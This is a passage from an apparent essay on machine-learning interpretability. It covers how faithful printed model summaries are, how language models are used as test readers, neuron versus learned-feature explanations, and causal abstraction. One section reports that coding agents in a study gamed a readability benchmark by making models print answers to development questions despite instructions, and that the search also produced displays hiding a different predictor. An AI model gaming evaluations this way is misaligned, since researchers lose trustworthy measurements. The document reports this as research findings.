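2. If enough of the variation is still unexplained, it fits a more flexible model to the errors of the first stage and adds the two predictions together.

The printed text leaves out the second stage and simplifies the first. It replaces each hinge of this kind with a × (x − t), as if the slope applied everywhere. The result is an ordinary linear equation, which matches the first stage exactly only when x is above the highest threshold in use. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a different kind of model.

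Singh and colleagues tried it on data from a known function, 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ plus a third part that rises with slope 1.5 when x₂ is positive but only 0.3 when x₂ is negative. HingeEBM printed

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

Suppose x₀ and x₁ are 0. When x₂ is 2, the printed equation gives 2.95, close to the true function's value of 3. When x₂ is −2, the equation gives −3.19, while the true value is −0.6. Singh and colleagues report that the hidden stage captures the bend, so the running predictor should be close to −0.6. A reader who relied on the printed equation would be off by about 2.6 and would also think that raising x₂ from −2 to −1 has five times its actual effect.

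One argument for calling HingeEBM interpretable is that every display leaves something out, and readers need a good summary. An experiment by Singh and colleagues offers evidence for this. They gave ten of their models to four AI systems that analyse data, and had GPT-4o compare the systems' work with analyses by experts. Average scores rose by 8–73%, while pointing the systems to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. In a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped the systems identify that gender had a small effect. An analyst can correctly judge from a simplified slope whether an input matters and in which direction.

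But the printed equation is in effect a distilled copy of the predictor, so Rudin's objection to such copies applies. An applicant with x₂ = −2 who wants to know what would change the decision gets a wrong answer that looks as exact as a correct one.

The two numbers for HingeEBM in the table also measure different things. Its excellent prediction rank comes from the full predictor on 65 datasets, while its 71% comes from the printed text of models fitted to artificial data. For some questions, Singh and colleagues computed the correct answer by running the fitted model, so a printout that was very unfaithful on those data would have failed. But many of the artificial functions are simple, so the hidden stage adds little to the predictions. The printout probably leaves out more on harder data, where the hidden stage accounts for the good rank.

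It would therefore be more accurate to call the printed equation interpretable and to report separately how far it departs from the predictor, which is easy to measure by running both on the same data. SmartAdditive is more cautious. It prints a single slope for an input only if a straight line accounts for more than 90% of the variation in that input's effect, and otherwise prints a table of values. On the same artificial data, it gave x₀ and x₁ a slope each and x₂ a table, so a reader could see the bend. However, it predicts far less well than HingeEBM.

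Several runs of the search produced split models of this kind, including one that displayed a linear equation but predicted with a hidden ensemble of 100 trees. If one score depends on the text and another on the predictions, a search can raise both by letting the text and the predictor differ. A better target would penalise disagreement between them on the datasets used to measure accuracy.

### Planted answers and changes of reader

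Some of the agents got high scores by having the models print answers to the development questions, although they had been instructed not to. Singh and colleagues detected this because those models did much worse on held-out questions. The problem was most prominent in runs with the coding agent Codex at its highest effort setting.

After the suspicious models were excluded, the scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.65 across 228 models. This correlation is slightly inflated, because the excluded models were those whose two scores disagreed most. The suspicious models still show why a test of readability needs questions that the designer of the form has never seen. A person designing a display for a known user study could make the same mistake without noticing.

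Singh and colleagues also tested whether the choice of language model mattered by having two others grade 41 of the printed models. GPT-5.4's results had a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-4o's, and Claude Haiku 4.5's had a correlation of 0.85. Language models therefore agree fairly well about which printed models are easy to read, at least when the printed models range from a one-line equation to a large ensemble.

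The remaining disagreement was systematic. GPT-5.4 was stricter overall, and models with long, complicated printouts lost the most, but small decision trees did better with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o. When the researchers reran the search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the search favoured linear models and compact trees, whereas earlier runs had favoured sums of curves and hinges. This fits the relational view, which predicts that a new reader will lead to new forms. But Singh and colleagues found that even repeated runs with the same agent and settings varied a good deal, so a single run with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence for that view.

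### Solving the task without the explanation

A reader can also pass a test by ignoring the text. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when they repeated and extended the ConSim experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. In these tests, a language model tries to predict a text classifier's decisions, such as whether it will label a short biography as that of a dentist, physician or surgeon. Depending on the condition, the language model first sees examples of the classifier's decisions, explanations of them, both or neither.

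The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right in half of them and wrong in the other half. If a is the share of the classifier's correct decisions that the language model predicts, and e is the share of its errors, then

score = 0.5a + 0.5e

A language model that always gives the true label gets a = 1 and e = 0, so it scores 0.5. Yet on several datasets, language models given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7. Since a can't exceed 1, e must have been above 0.4, which means these models predicted more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts misled both.

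Explanations added little to this. With three of the four language models tested, the gains were small compared with the variation between settings, and with the fourth the pattern reversed. In the dentist example, one method characterised the class by words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another by words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which it marked as counting against the class. The average score was 0.712 with both methods, though one would expect the first to be far more helpful. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier, even where it disagreed, generally made the results worse. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

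Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves, but note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused. The models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering, so larger ones may behave differently.

ConSim had already replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this shortcut, but Poché and colleagues show that doing so creates another. They invented an explanation that contains only the name of the predicted class. It is useless when the class names are visible, because it explains the prediction "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". But when the names are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the language model can again solve the task from what it already knows. This explanation beat every real method they tested. Hiding the names inside the explanations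 as well wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a list of surgical terms reveals the class almost as clearly.

They recommend including such an empty explanation in every test with hidden names, using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, choosing tasks that language models can't solve from prior knowledge, and reporting results for several language models separately.

The same shortcut could distort any comparison of forms on a familiar subject. A language model could say when a car should brake without reading the tree or the formula, so both would appear equally clear. The badly designed programs in Booth and colleagues' study guarded against this with human readers. As a control, Bashir and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a good MicroRTS program without any explanation. It reproduced only 42% of the original policies' match results, compared with 84% when it had the explanations.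 Singh and colleagues used artificial inputs, x₀, x₁ and so on, which have no meaning that a language model could exploit.

### Whether people and language models rank forms alike

Even a test without shortcuts measures how well a language model reads, so its results apply to people only if people and language models find the same forms easier to read. Singh and colleagues say their tests do not show whether this is true.

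*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It adapted five published studies of explanations so that 14 language models could take part, then checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, and individual language models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. However, three of the five studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions, swapping two neighbours reduces the correlation to 0.5, and a random order scores 0.5 or more half the time. A score of 0.5 from one language model in one such study is therefore very weak evidence that it agrees with people, though the overall average is still well above the zero expected from guessing.

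Kenny and colleagues also compared different kinds of explanation, such as a list of causes and an example of what would have changed the result. These contain different information. Two forms of the same policy contain the same information, and a calculation of theirs suggests that such forms will be harder to rank. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average scores with two forms, and let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which a language model's scores differ from people's. The language model is certain to rank the forms in the same order as people if

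|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

A language model that outscores people by the same amount with both forms therefore causes no problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people get 80% right with a tree and 70% with a paragraph, while a language model gets 85% and 90%. Its advantage over people is 5 points with the tree and 20 with the paragraph. That 15-point difference is larger than the 10-point gap between people's scores, so the language model does better with the paragraph even though people do better with the tree.

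People and language models quite likely differ in which forms they read well. People see a drawn tree as a picture, whereas a language model often receives it as lines of text, and it has had far more practice with prose than any person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that written explanations helped language models much more than people. Readers saw GPT-4's answer to one yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. Explanations raised the accuracy of 28 people only from 61.4% to 63.4%, although their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. For language models, which predicted the answers of GPT-4 and two other models, the average gain was about 15 points for a stronger reader and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people answered, the language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the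 time, while two unrelated readers would often agree on half.

Prose explanations do not always help a language model predict another model's answers, though. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an explanation that restated the most influential evidence in fluent sentences helped very little.

Evidence of agreement between language models and people is better within a single notation. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and Maurer, 2025) compared programmers' brain activity, recorded as they read clean and confusing code, with a language model's *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected each piece of text is to the model. Perplexity tended to jump where the programmers' brain responses indicated confusion, and larger jumps went with stronger responses. A language model might therefore help find the confusing lines in a program, but the study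 doesn't show that it could predict whether people would understand the program better as a tree.

None of these studies gave people and language models the same policy in several notations and compared which notations worked best for each. The highway experiment would be a good start, because its four displays already exist and people predicted better with the tree than with either text. If language models did better with the text, designers who relied on them to choose a display would choose the wrong one for human readers.

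## Choosing the units and the language when explaining a neural network

A large language model has billions of weights, too many for a person to read from start to finish, so researchers explain it piece by piece. They have to choose which pieces to describe and what language to describe them in, and both choices affect how interpretable the network seems.

### Neurons and learned features

A *neuron* uses learned weights and a fixed curve to combine the numbers it receives into a single number, its *activation*. It fires when the activation is large. A layer of 4,000 neurons produces a list of 4,000 activations for each *token*, a word or part of a word. To explain a neuron, researchers usually collect the inputs on which it fires most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common.

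*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the standard objection to this method. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In the image classifier Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* takes the same view of ordinary networks and proposes training new ones in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections. This resembles Rudin's advice to build an interpretable model from the start.

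Researchers can describe an existing network in units other than its neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 3 when a picture shows a cat, and 3 and −3 when it shows a car. The first neuron fires for both. But half the sum of the two activations is 3 for cats and 0 for cars, and half the difference is 0 for cats and 3 for cars. These combinations, or *directions*, contain the same information as the neurons, but each responds to only cats or only cars. Each direction combines several neurons, just as each test in an oblique tree combines several inputs.

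Two neurons have room for only two directions that don't interfere. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation of it. The two neurons above, for example, are polysemantic without any superposition.

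A *sparse autoencoder* searches for overlapping directions. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a *learned feature*, and each f, usually zero, is how strongly that feature is present. The rewriting of the cat and car neurons was exact, but this sum only approximates the activations. Studying learned features is therefore partly like studying a distilled tree, because the researcher may miss whatever the autoencoder failed to copy.

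### When two jobs are one

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the standard view but now thinks that researchers misread the early evidence. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

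The neuron detects two things if we describe it in terms of objects, but only one if we describe it in terms of shapes. These descriptions make different predictions. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should also activate for an open collar and not for a cat seen from behind. We need such tests to show that a description is more than a convenient label, because any two things have something in common and a clever enough description might make every neuron seem to detect a single thing.

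Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so Cammarata counts each neuron as two *poles* and describes them separately. A neuron that was positive for French and negative for legal text would have two jobs, one for each pole. By this estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

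Cammarata warns that the 90% figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditing tool assigned "unrelated jobs" to the same neuron because it used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

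Cammarata thinks the exact count matters little compared with why concepts share a neuron. If a network packs concepts together arbitrarily, knowing one of a neuron's functions doesn't help explain the others, but if a neuron develops new functions from old ones, they can be understood together. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. This claim about development is easier to test than the 90% figure, since researchers can save a network at many points in training and see how its neurons change.

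Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were originally easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that after retraining with later improvements in network design, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them are. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. If networks packed concepts together for lack of room, the neurons in smaller versions should have been harder to interpret.

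*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running internal state. A method called the *J-lens* translates this list into words that it makes the model more likely to produce.

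One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a random mixture, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name. A description of what activates a neuron may therefore be no use for explaining what the neuron does.

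Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron contributing several concepts at different times. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. A fact depends on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

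The 1% also depends on the translation. The J-lens measures how a small change in the internal state would affect the output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and that discarding them gives better readings. A better lens could reveal second concepts that the original missed, or remove spurious ones.

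Neurons chosen with the help of such readings are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### How many neurons a reader needs

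*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. Given a description, another language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. For a neuron that detects Colorado, the description "American states" would probably also do well, because few random passages mention any state.

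In a second, more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones that a language model had simulated from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage that switching the neuron off does to the model's predictions. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, but find that most have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

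They also found that few neurons matter for any given token. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

A small share of a large network can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models have to keep for each token to limit the rise in their error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At five seconds each, reading the descriptions of those 286,000 neurons would take almost 400 hours for a single token. The number also rises with size in the post's three other families of ordinary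 (not mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

The share of active neurons kept depends on which neurons are counted. Goodfire left one subnetwork untouched, the expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%. NEXUS gained a larger difference in the same way, by leaving neural skills out of its rule counts.

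So even if every neuron has a clear description, the network may be impossible to understand as a whole, just as the drone trees were. Sceptics of Cammarata's essay make related points. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Cammarata agrees that the work is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

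However, answering a narrow question doesn't require reading all 286,000 descriptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace the neurons that cause a particular behaviour, and find that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features. That removes one of the main reasons for preferring learned features, at least in language models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, neurons are less complete and less interpretable than the directions in which activations vary most. The best units may well differ between networks.

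Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to describe every component. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety problems, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and also studies models at several levels of abstraction. On the relational view this is reasonable, because someone who wants to know why a model covered up an action needs different units from someone who wants to predict its next word.

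### Attention heads as Python programs

The descriptions of neurons above are in English. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried code instead, for a different kind of unit. An *attention head* determines how much information each token takes from the other tokens in a text. For a text of n tokens, it produces an n × n table of weights. Hayes and colleagues looked for short Python programs that produce the same table from the text alone:

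1. They recorded the tables that each head produced on simple children's stories.
2. They gave the largest 2.5% of the weights to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, and asked for a program that would reproduce the pattern.
3. They ran the program, showed Claude its best and worst results, and asked for a revision.
4. They collected the programs for all the heads and chose the best match for each head from the whole collection.

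They did this for four language models with 1,664 heads in total, at a cost of about $150. Their measure of fidelity compares the two tables entry by entry:

fidelity = (sum of the smaller of each pair of weights) ÷ (sum of the larger)

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all the weight on the first. Adding up the smaller of the two weights for each token gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3. The fidelity is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or 54%, even though the program found the most important token.

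The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. The last step raised these averages a lot. For 99.9% of TinyLlama's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, and choosing it raised the average by 39 percentage points. Many heads evidently do similar things, so one program can describe several of them. But a program chosen from hundreds for the best fit may match a head's pattern without capturing the reason for it.

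Code has an advantage over prose because researchers can run it inside the network. Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' tables with the programs' tables, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% with only 5–10% of the heads replaced.

The programs look less impressive when compared with simply deleting the heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did, at every proportion tested. In TinyLlama, the two raised perplexity equally until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On question-answering tests in GPT-2, they gave nearly the same results until about half the heads were gone. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token of the text and contribute little, so a program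 can replace one successfully without explaining anything important to the model's performance.

Hayes and colleagues prefer code because prose descriptions can be ambiguous and nobody can insert them into a network. Their experiments compare programs with other programs and with deletion, not with prose labels, and they did not involve readers. The results therefore show that code allows a stricter test, but not that it helps people understand a head better. The programs can also call existing language-analysis software. A single call that finds the subject of a sentence may be easy to read, but it can run another trained network, which would become visible if the call were unfolded.

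The programs also reproduce only where each head attends. The network's own weights still determine what information the head takes from those positions.

### Scores that depend on the examples

Prose descriptions need another test, which researchers usually leave to language models. One model describes each learned feature from examples that activate it, and another tries to predict the feature's activations from the description. Researchers use the scores to compare designs of sparse autoencoder. A language model may answer without using the description, and the scores have a further problem, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

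They kept the features the same and changed the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description, or the description's wording. They used four scores:

- *Simulation* compares predicted with actual activations, token by token.
- *Detection* tests whether the scoring model can pick out the passages that activate the feature.
- *Fuzzing* asks whether marked tokens are the right ones.
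- *Purity* measures whether only the described concept activates the feature strongly.

The table shows how much of the variation in each score reflects lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that a feature's score stays the same whatever else changes, and values around 0 mean that its score under one condition barely predicts its score under another. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

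| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

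Rewording a description has little effect on the scores, except for fuzzing, but drawing new examples from the same texts has a very large one. When features were ranked by simulation, detection or purity, the ten best in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

Van der Ben and colleagues also measured how much of the total variation in scores came from each source. For simulation in Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% in one model and 62% in the other. The design had its largest share, 11%, for detection in Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%. On every score and in both models, the choices in the testing procedure together accounted for more of the variation than the design, which the scores were supposed to compare.

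Some dependence on the texts is reasonable, since a feature for programming code will rarely activate on Wikipedia. But this difference in content can't explain why the best features also changed between two general collections of web text. The study used one scoring model, one layer of each network and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Average scores varied much less than those of individual features. In Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. This problem therefore affects claims about neurons or features in general less than claims that a particular feature is unusually easy to interpret. Researchers who pick individual features to monitor or steer a model need the second kind of claim, so they should at least repeat the test with new examples.

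### A mapping that contains the algorithm

Researchers sometimes make the more ambitious claim that a network as a whole follows a certain algorithm. To test this, they map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, change the state that corresponds to one variable, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This approach is called *causal abstraction*. The mapping is itself written in a language, which may be restrictive or permissive.

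Suppose a small network computes the three-sign braking policy and has a different internal state for each of the eight situations. Here are two algorithms it might be following:

- Count the signs, N = C + F + W, and brake if N is at least 2.
- Work out D = (F and W) and E = (C and (F or W)), and brake if either holds.

Since each internal state occurs in only one situation, a lookup table with eight entries can translate the states into values of N. When the car ahead is close and the road is wet, N is 2. If a researcher changes N to 1, the table supplies the state for a situation with one sign, and the network doesn't brake, as the first algorithm predicts. Another table translates the same states into D and E. In the same situation, D is 0 and E is 1, and changing E to 0 also produces a state in which the network doesn't brake. Both algorithms pass the tests, although only the first counts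 signs. The tests don't distinguish between them because the tables perform the computation that the algorithms describe.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm, that different inputs lead to different internal states, and that each layer has states which lead to every possible output. They also experimented on language models with random weights, which can't do the task they were tested on, working out who receives something in a sentence. With a flexible enough mapping, 100% of interventions on these untrained models produced the result that the algorithm predicted.

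The claim that a network follows an algorithm means little until someone states which mappings between the network and the algorithm are allowed. The mapping can contain much of the algorithm, just as the interpreter in the invariance theorem can contain most of a short program's complexity.

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that researchers usually allow only simple mappings, such as weighted sums of activations, and can test them on inputs not used to find them. Nineteen signs give 524,288 situations. A lookup table built from half of them has no entries for the other half. If a weighted sum found on the first half also gives the right count on the second, that is real evidence about the network.

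This restores much of the content, but neither safeguard is enough alone. A flexible mapping could recover all nineteen signs from the internal state and count them itself, and it would succeed on new inputs too. If the mapping is restricted to weighted sums, a network that counts but stores the count in a more complicated way would fail the test. This is the dilemma in the title, and no general rule determines how complex the mapping should be allowed to be.

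Even a weighted sum can perform part of the computation that an explanation attributes to the network. If nineteen neurons each store one sign, adding up their activations gives the number of signs, whether or not the network ever adds them up. A single neuron whose activation follows the count would be better evidence that the network counts, because the mapping only has to read one number. This is a reason to try neurons before learned features. When both give equally good explanations, the neuron explanation relies less on the mapping and so reveals more about the network.
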